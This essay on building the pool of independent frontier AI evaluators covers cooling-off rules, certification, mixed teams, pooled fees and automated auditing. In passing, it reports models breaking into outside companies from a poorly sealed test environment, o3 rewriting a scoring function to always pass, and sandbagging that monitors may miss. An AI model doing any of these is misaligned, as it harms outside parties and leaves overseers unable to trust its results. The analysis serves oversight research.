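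None of today's embedded evaluators is close to a three-year limit, since the agreements date from autumn 2026. Like the nuclear inspectors, many may leave long before a limit affects them. If the average stay were two years, 12 people would leave the 24 posts every year even without a limit, and a limit would matter only for the few who stayed longest. Those few would know the company best and probably also have the closest ties to it.

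Rotating whole organisations would be much harder. Only four groups have embedded assessments at OpenAI, and only METR has employee-like access at Anthropic. Removing METR from Anthropic would take away every experienced member of the team at once. A company could get much of the benefit by adding a second evaluator from another organisation before the first one leaves, so the two can compare notes.

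### Recent lab staff as specialist subcontractors

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, but they recognise that the field may be too small for long ones. As a compromise, they would let people who recently worked at a frontier AI company serve as subcontractors, each with a narrow technical task within a larger audit led by someone else. They would require any such departure from normal practice to be justified and prominently disclosed. Kalkar and colleagues also accept specialist subcontractors, as long as one lead organisation remains accountable.

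In the example above, applying the rules only to lead auditors makes them much easier to meet. Four labs need four lead auditors, and even the broadest ban leaves 24 people to choose from. The other 16 can still contribute as specialists. American financial auditing divides the work in much the same way, with the strictest limits on the lead and reviewing partners. But this works only if some of the 24 are able to lead, and experience inside a lab may help make someone a good lead auditor.

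The obvious way to get around such a rule is to appoint a nominal lead auditor while the subcontractor does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues reply that this could happen under any rules, so it isn't a decisive objection. They also suggest having lead auditors sign their findings, since this has improved results in financial auditing.

A cooling-off rule could hide a conflict of interest that would otherwise be visible. Without the rule, an expert who had just left OpenAI could lead an audit openly, and readers could take her history into account. If the rule barred her from leading it, her new employer would have a reason to put someone else's name on the report and have her lead the work anyway.

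Signatures help only if the person signing has something to lose. An accountant who signs a false audit report can lose her licence and be sued. An AI evaluator has no licence, so for now a signature puts only her reputation at risk. Signatures may still help in a field where most people know each other, but much less than the evidence from accounting suggests.

Team size matters more than either reply. On a team as small as the one behind METR's November study of Anthropic, one recent insider working full time would do 40% of the work, which is too much to count as a narrow task. Her share would fall to 17% on a team of six and 5% on a team of twenty. The compromise fits the large audits that Brundage and colleagues have in mind better than the small studies evaluators do today.

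Several practical checks could reveal a front. The lead could write down the subcontractor's task before work begins and report afterwards who reached each main conclusion. A second evaluator with no tie to the lab could repeat one important test. Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body to check a random selection of assessments, along with high-stakes ones and any that attract credible complaints. An inspector from such a body could ask the lead to explain the evidence without the subcontractor in the room.

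Brundage and colleagues also propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. If a register had listed past employers, with dates, readers of METR's four-company report could have seen where Cunningham used to work. A register would cost little and take nobody off a team. But it couldn't show who had done the thinking on a particular audit, so it would do little against fronts. A public list of people with access to a lab's internal systems might also help attackers, which is a reason to publish career histories but not current assignments.

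Former employees' shares complicate the timing of a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues say lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit should disclose theirs. But many frontier companies are private, and former employees can't always sell their shares at short notice. Someone could finish a one-year cooling-off period with most of her wealth still in her old employer. A lead auditor's cooling-off period should therefore last one year or until she has sold her shares, whichever is later.

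### Lost knowledge, lost recruits and leaks

A former employee's knowledge of a lab is most useful in the months just after she leaves, when a cooling-off rule would forbid her to use it. If that knowledge stays current for two years, a one-year ban covers half of that time. Less would be lost if she could answer the evaluation team's questions in writing, with her answers kept on file. She could then tell the team which logs to request without having a say in its conclusions.

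Bans on joining a lab could put off recruits. A rule against joining any company one had assessed in the past year would have closed four major developers to everybody who worked on METR's risk report. A young engineer might reasonably take a job at a lab instead of becoming an evaluator. It would help to exempt people with minor roles, as the SEC does for junior staff who worked ten hours or less on an audit, and to pay people while they wait. If three METR evaluators a year left for labs, paying each of them for a year would cost about $0.9 million to $1.5 million in total at the salaries METR advertises, which it could afford from its recent donations.

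Leaks are a bigger problem for rotation than for cooling-off. An evaluator who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would remember the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November study. She would have signed a confidentiality agreement, but she would still know which research methods had worked and might reveal one through a passing question to an OpenAI engineer.

Merging companies handle a similar risk with what Brundage and colleagues describe as "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. They also suggest having different auditors examine different parts of a company, so that no one person sees everything. An auditor's departure is then less dangerous, but she is harder to replace because fewer colleagues know her part. A lab that insisted on dividing the work this way would have a good argument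 against short limits on how long auditors may serve.

If AI regulators copied accounting's cooling-off rule unchanged, they would also give labs an incentive to hire away strict evaluators. Under section 206, an audit firm loses a client when one of its auditors takes a top finance job there. A listed company gains little from that, since another large firm can do the audit. But suppose a law barred METR from assessing any lab that had recently hired one of its evaluators into a senior post. A lab that found METR too strict could get rid of it for a year by hiring one evaluator, and there might be no equally capable replacement.

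It would be safer to restrict the person, as the bank examiners' rule does, or the lab that hires her. Evaluation organizations probably can't do this through their employment contracts, because METR and several of the largest labs are based in California, which doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from taking a new job. A lab could promise not to recruit its embedded evaluators for a year, but such a promise between employers might break competition law. A binding cooling-off period would therefore probably need a statute, whereas METR could immediately require its staff to step aside during job talks.

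## What could widen the pool?

Rotation and cooling-off rules would be easier to apply if more people could do the work. But if the field grew tenfold by hiring from the same few fellowships, it would keep most of its blind spots, because evaluators who make the same mistakes add little to each other's judgement. The field needs both more evaluators and more variety among them, and some proposals would increase one but reduce the other.

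### Certificates, registers and blind tests

A certificate would let someone with no contacts in the field show that she can do the work. According to Fathom, companies now find evaluators mainly through reputation and personal networks, and the largest call one of a few well-known evaluators. Shea Brown of BABL AI would build an accreditation system first.

Other practitioners support certification but expect less of it. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that the job takes technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each it takes and who should issue certificates, and some doubted that certificates would make practice consistent enough to improve the work. Groves and colleagues conclude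 that certification is "not a silver bullet" and recommend separate tracks, so that someone who checks AI in finance doesn't have to prove the same skills as someone who checks social media. The interviews can show the range of opinion, but not how common each view is or whether certified evaluators do better work.

Frontier evaluation might need several tracks. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* sorts audits into five categories, including tests of a system's behaviour and audits of how a developer designs its training runs, and few people will be good at both.

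Kalkar and colleagues propose a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential, which could be modelled on an existing certificate in AI governance. Holders would have to renew it periodically, and an organisation could keep its status as an independent verification organisation (IVO) only while its staff held current certificates. They cite a credential for privacy specialists that lasts two years. Leading developers each release a model about every two months, so an evaluator certified for two years would see about twelve releases from each developer before renewing.

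The testers would also borrow proficiency tests from forensic laboratories. Where possible, they would slip simulated cases into an evaluator's ordinary work without telling her which ones they were. For example, they might hide a doctored transcript among a thousand real ones. These tests would show how carefully she works on a normal day, which an examination can't show.

Blind tests need many cases to be informative. If an evaluator finds eight of ten planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for her true success rate runs from 44% to 97%. If she finds 80 of 100, it narrows to between 71% and 87%. But somebody has to invent 100 realistic flaws, and the people who can do that are already the scarcest evaluators. Organisations could share the work by pooling their cases, but the cases would stop being useful once candidates started telling each other the answers.

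A proficiency test also can't show that the field's methods work. Kalkar and colleagues point out that someone can apply a method correctly even when the method doesn't support the conclusion. If today's evaluators write the test, newcomers may pass by learning the evaluators' mistakes. Certification would then open the field to people without connections while making them think more like those already in it. Examiners from outside the field would reduce that risk.

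California and Connecticut have already passed laws on who may check AI systems.

| Law | What it creates | Who has to take part | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency designates IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods | Organisations that want the status; developers need not use them | Designation by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | A state register of AI auditors | AI auditors | Registration by 2029 |
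| Connecticut HB 5222 | A pilot in which up to five IVOs assess AI systems against standards set by the state | Nobody, but verified companies can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases | Passed in May 2026 |

As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, none of these laws provides for training evaluators. SB 813 will attract new evaluators only if customers prefer designated organisations. Connecticut's law gives companies a better reason to pay for a check, since passing one may help them in court, but its pilot is limited to five organisations and will employ few people. California's register could at least show how many evaluators there are, which the field doesn't currently know. If it also recorded their specialisms and previous employers, it would show how varied the evaluators are.

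Fathom reports that people are also discouraged from entering the field because nobody has settled who is liable if an AI system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would help small firms, which could not survive a claim over a catastrophe, but it would also remove one of the few penalties for careless work. Brown would prefer specialised insurance. Insurers could charge careless evaluators more, although they have little past experience to base prices on.

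### Teams that mix professions

Mixed teams could widen the pool sooner than certificates could, because security testers, biologists and accountants are already trained. A lead auditor who understands frontier models would hire them for the parts of an assessment that match their skills, so no one person would need every skill on the interviewees' list.

Much of the evaluation work may suit people who don't know how a model computes its answers, such as security auditors. Apollo Research notes that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, a company's monitoring may not cover every place where it runs its models. A security auditor could check this by comparing a list of deployments with the monitoring records.

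Checking that a test environment is sealed off is ordinary security work, and an episode at Anthropic shows its value. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and nobody noticed the break-ins at the time, according to *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026).

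Accountants have also put themselves forward. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that certified public accountants have the credibility and skills to address AI's "trust problem", though the journal is the profession's own magazine and this view is to be expected. Langenbucher (2026) treats established auditors as one of three groups of possible gatekeepers for AI, alongside new entrants and bodies with public accreditation.

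Evaluation teams could also recruit from the older community of people who audit algorithms. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that did such audits or closely related work. The AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members would together employ about 438 people if each were as large as METR. Most of the auditors in the catalogue have probably never tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, but many will know more than frontier evaluators do about harms such as discrimination, so they could make teams more varied.

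Mixed teams still take some of the frontier evaluators' time. Suppose three people on a team of six come from other professions, and each needs a fifth of a frontier evaluator's time for explanations and checking. The team then saves the equivalent of 2.4 frontier evaluators rather than three. This is still a large saving, and it should grow as the newcomers learn.

### Does the Accenture partnership add evaluators?

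Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, announced in September 2026, is the largest attempt so far to bring in a conventional professional-services firm. Whether it adds evaluators depends on whom Accenture hires. If Accenture built a team of 200 and hired half of them from existing evaluation groups with 420 staff between them, those groups would lose nearly a quarter of their people and the field would gain 100. If it hired only a tenth from those groups, they would lose 20 people and the field would gain 180. Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, already specialised in AI, so the first people on the project had probably done related work. Later recruits are more likely to be new to the field, because retraining its own engineers and consultants costs Accenture less than outbidding METR. The partnership will therefore probably draw on existing evaluators at first and add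 new ones later. Accenture could show whether this is happening by publishing how many recruits had evaluated frontier models before.

Its effect on variety is harder to predict. Consultants and security testers will have different habits from people who came through an AI safety fellowship. But if they all learn frontier evaluation at Anthropic, on its models and with its funding, they may pick up the company's assumptions along with its methods.

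Accenture also has a conflict of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Accenture appears to fail this test, because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid IVOs to sell advice or repairs to companies they evaluate, as American law forbids auditors to sell their clients certain other services. A large consultancy can staff a new practice quickly because it sells many services to many companies, but those sales also make it less independent.

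The letter also asks developers to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. If Accenture and METR examined the same safeguard separately and published where their findings differed, readers would learn more than from either alone, despite Accenture's conflict of interest.

### Pooled fees and steady demand

Freedman and Hadfield argue that the field lacks a system that "requires and rewards independent evaluation", rather than talent. They say METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, security companies and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise. In their view, requiring such evaluation by law would create a market, which would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Freedman has an interest in this argument because he runs Fathom, which promotes IVOs.

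The idea that a legal duty to commission evaluations would widen the pool seems to contradict Beth Barnes, who says METR can raise money but can't find people. Both claims could be true of different employers. METR already offers up to $503,000 a year, and more demand next month would not give anyone the experience it wants. An audit firm could retrain 50 of its staff, but that would be foolish if developers might stop ordering the work next year. A lasting legal duty would therefore do more to widen the pool than to fill METR's current vacancies.

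Recruiting security specialists for mixed evaluation teams might also set off competition for them. Irwin reports that the US Defense Department is setting up third-party certification by private assessors for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. Some of the specialists may take that work instead.

In a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh call for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and collect fees from developers that opted in. It would also assign an auditor to each job, so developers would no longer choose their own. Kalkar and colleagues would make the fees compulsory, as they are for drug companies, which have helped pay for the US regulator's reviews since 1992. A compulsory scheme would take longer to pass, but a developer could not leave it after a critical report.

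The cost would be modest. The earlier example of three assessments a year at eight developers required 36 full-time people. At $400,000 each, their salaries would come to $14.4 million a year. Doubling that to cover computing, management and other costs gives $28.8 million, or $3.6 million per developer. By comparison, the Accenture partnership plans to spend at least $2 billion over five years, or $400 million a year.

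A small share of such a fund could train a useful number of people. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside money for training, proficiency tests and new entrants. A tenth of the $28.8 million would support about 37 trainees for a year at the $6,400 a month that MATS pays its fellows, not counting the cost of mentors or computing. Fees would also make evaluators less dependent on a few donors, which would partly answer Bak-Coleman's complaint about who funds the field.

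Neutral assignment could help newcomers, but it might also favour the best-known groups. Kalkar and colleagues want the fund to choose organisations by demonstrated competence and past performance, and also to rotate work among qualified ones without favouring incumbents. A new organisation has no past performance, but it could start building a record by repeating tests that another team has already done, for which Kalkar and colleagues propose a separate reserve. This would also give the fund a check on the original results.

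The main risk is who controls the clearinghouse. The Federation of American Scientists proposal itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. An administration with strong views about AI could accredit evaluators who share them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a non-profit could run the scheme instead, as one does for financial auditors.

### Government help while the field grows

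New evaluators take time to train, so a demanding law could take effect before there were enough people to carry it out. The transition period that Representative Sara Jacobs described to Irwin, with the government doing some of the assessments, would help fill that gap.

A law could also phase in the assessments it requires. In the earlier illustration, each extra assessment a year took 12 more full-time people, so a law that raised the yearly number by one every two years would give the field two years to find each group of 12. Illinois has given its auditors about a year and a half to prepare.

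Fixed dates may arrive before there are enough evaluators. But if a law waited until enough certified people existed, developers could postpone their own audits by hiring those people. Jacobs's approach avoids both problems, provided the government has its own staff.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a budget of about $10 million a year, could not do much of this work now. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federally funded research centre that could "recruit competitively from the same pools as industry". The government would gain evaluators by taking them from other employers, so the laboratory would widen the pool only if it also trained people.

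Secondments have the same weakness. A seconded employee works for another organisation for a set period and then returns. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets US agencies borrow people from universities and some non-profits, but not from ordinary companies, usually for up to two years. If METR lent the government an evaluator, METR would be one person short, and the field would gain only if she taught her temporary colleagues.

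Secondments in the other direction look more promising. A bank examiner, a nuclear inspector or a government virologist could spend a year on an evaluation team, then return to their own agency with the skills. The team would gain someone with a different background, whom the government could call on during the transition. Twenty secondments at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, a small sum for a government but two-fifths of the American centre's budget. No published study shows how well this works for AI evaluation.

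The government can also hire outside testers. In Scale AI's account of its agreement with the former US AI Safety Institute, the government would create benchmarks and independent organisations would do the technical testing. A few officials could direct a large workforce this way. But a frontier developer can buy a stake in a tester, as Meta did when it bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. Any such scheme needs a rule for when this happens to an approved tester.

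### What AI can take over

Every proposal so far is a way to find more people. AI could instead reduce the number needed. Evaluators already use it heavily, as METR did to read the evidence on the Hugging Face attack.

Hall and Thompson tested how well models do this kind of reading. They gave several models transcripts of AI agents at work and asked them to find misbehaviour that human reviewers had already identified. With the models set to wrongly flag 5% of the transcripts without misbehaviour, the best ones caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score, and around 80% of sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. Every model caught a case where OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the scoring function so that it always passed.

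How useful these seemingly high rates are depends on how rare the misbehaviour is. The table applies the sandbagging rates to transcript collections of different sizes. The first two collections each have 1,300 transcripts, about as many as in the Hugging Face investigation.

| Transcripts | Share with sandbagging | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
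| 1,300 | 10% | 104 | 26 | 59 | 64% |
| 1,300 | 1% | 10 | 3 | 64 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 49,950 | 1.6% |

In the last row, people would have to check 50,750 flagged transcripts. At ten minutes each, this would take about five people a year, and 200 cases would still go unnoticed. That is still far less work than reading a million transcripts by hand. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not where it is important to catch almost every instance. Their detection rate for sandbagging may also be too optimistic. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage a task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning, and a model with its own motive might hide the sabotage better.

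Automated marking can fail without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* describes five faults in the software used to check benchmarks, any of which can change or reverse the conclusion. For instance, a program might pick the wrong answer out of a model's reply, or an edit meant to make a question harder might leave it unchanged. The paper's self-audit covered five safety benchmarks and two models, and none of the ten combinations produced a confirmed finding after six checks. These checks could help only once a person suspected the software.

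Models do worst at deciding what to test. METR's researchers had models design evaluations for them and found none useful. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that on every job she helps clients define what "good" means, because no clear standards exist. Better models may be much more useful here, but somebody will still have to decide which harms matter to the people affected.

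Automation also makes evaluators depend on the companies they assess. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Hall and Thompson have not yet established whether models judge other models from the same company more leniently. When they tried to use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, both refused to label the transcripts, although different instructions might have worked. A developer's decisions about what its models refuse to do could therefore interrupt an audit of that developer.

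An evaluator could reduce these risks by having models from two developers read the same material. The two models may still make the same mistakes, because developers train on much of the same text, so she should also read a random sample of the transcripts that neither model flagged to look for what both missed.

If automation halved the human work in the earlier illustration, 18 people could do what had taken 36. It could also make teams more varied. A virologist who can't program could have an AI agent build the software for her test and spend her time judging the biology. But newcomers may learn to recognise misbehaviour partly by reading transcripts, and automation removes much of that reading. A team that used automation to avoid hiring beginners would get more done now but have fewer experienced evaluators in five years.

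### Would fast growth produce false comfort?

Keller Scholl warned in *Transformer* magazine in July 2026 that independent audits could create a false sense of safety. According to Kalkar and colleagues, he compares AI auditors to the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these agencies and could go to another one if they didn't like a rating. Investors trusted the top ratings until the housing market collapsed.

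Fast growth could make this worse, because new firms need clients and a checklist is the easiest audit to teach and the cheapest to sell. Kalkar and colleagues also fear that evaluation will be reduced to streamlined checklists with little science in them.

The record of financial auditing suggests that licences and examinations don't prevent poor work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (2024) reported that in about 40% of the company audits it reviewed in 2022, the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, up from about 29% two years earlier. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) reported an average of 13% across 312 audits by the American firms of the six largest international networks. The 40% and 13% figures cover different groups of firms, so they don't show how much auditing improved. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky. Even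 so, auditors still do some poor work after generations of licensing. AI evaluation has no licences, and no inspectors who could calculate such a rate.

A defender of audits can reply that without them, the public has only the companies' word. Freedman and Hadfield point out that people know about the 2026 attacks only because the companies chose to disclose them. An audit that finds some problems seems better than no audit.

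That holds only if people don't become much less careful. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models have a serious hidden fault, and audits catch four of them. If people use the audited models just as they would unaudited ones, the expected harm falls by 40%. But if people rely on models twice as much because they passed, the six remaining faults do as much harm as twelve would have. With these figures, audits increase the expected harm once reliance rises by more than two-thirds. Nobody has measured how much people relax when an AI model passes an audit, so Scholl's objection remains open.

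Better reporting would reduce the danger. Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting each finding to the version and use that the evaluators tested, and allowing evaluators to report that they had too little evidence to decide. That would stop developers from passing by withholding information. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template, based on a survey of 28 earlier works, for describing the circumstances of an evaluation as well as its results. Both would help careful readers, but not customers who see only the word "verified" on a website.

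Checklists are also reasonable for some jobs. The talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* describes a narrow kind of assessment in which the assessor answers a true-or-false question, such as whether a company kept a particular commitment. People from other professions could learn to do this fairly quickly, but the answer gives false comfort when someone presents it as a judgement that the model is safe.

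For work that needs more judgement, how fast the field grows depends on how many newcomers an experienced evaluator can supervise. Suppose the field starts with 40 qualified people, each trains one newcomer a year, and every newcomer can then train others at the same rate. The field would reach 320 people after three years, enough for the most demanding case in the earlier calculation, but all the newcomers would have learned the work, directly or indirectly, from the same 40 people. If newcomers from unfamiliar professions needed twice as much supervision, reaching 320 would take a little over five years. A legislature in a hurry would therefore be tempted to favour recruits from familiar professions, which would produce a larger field with much the same blind spots.
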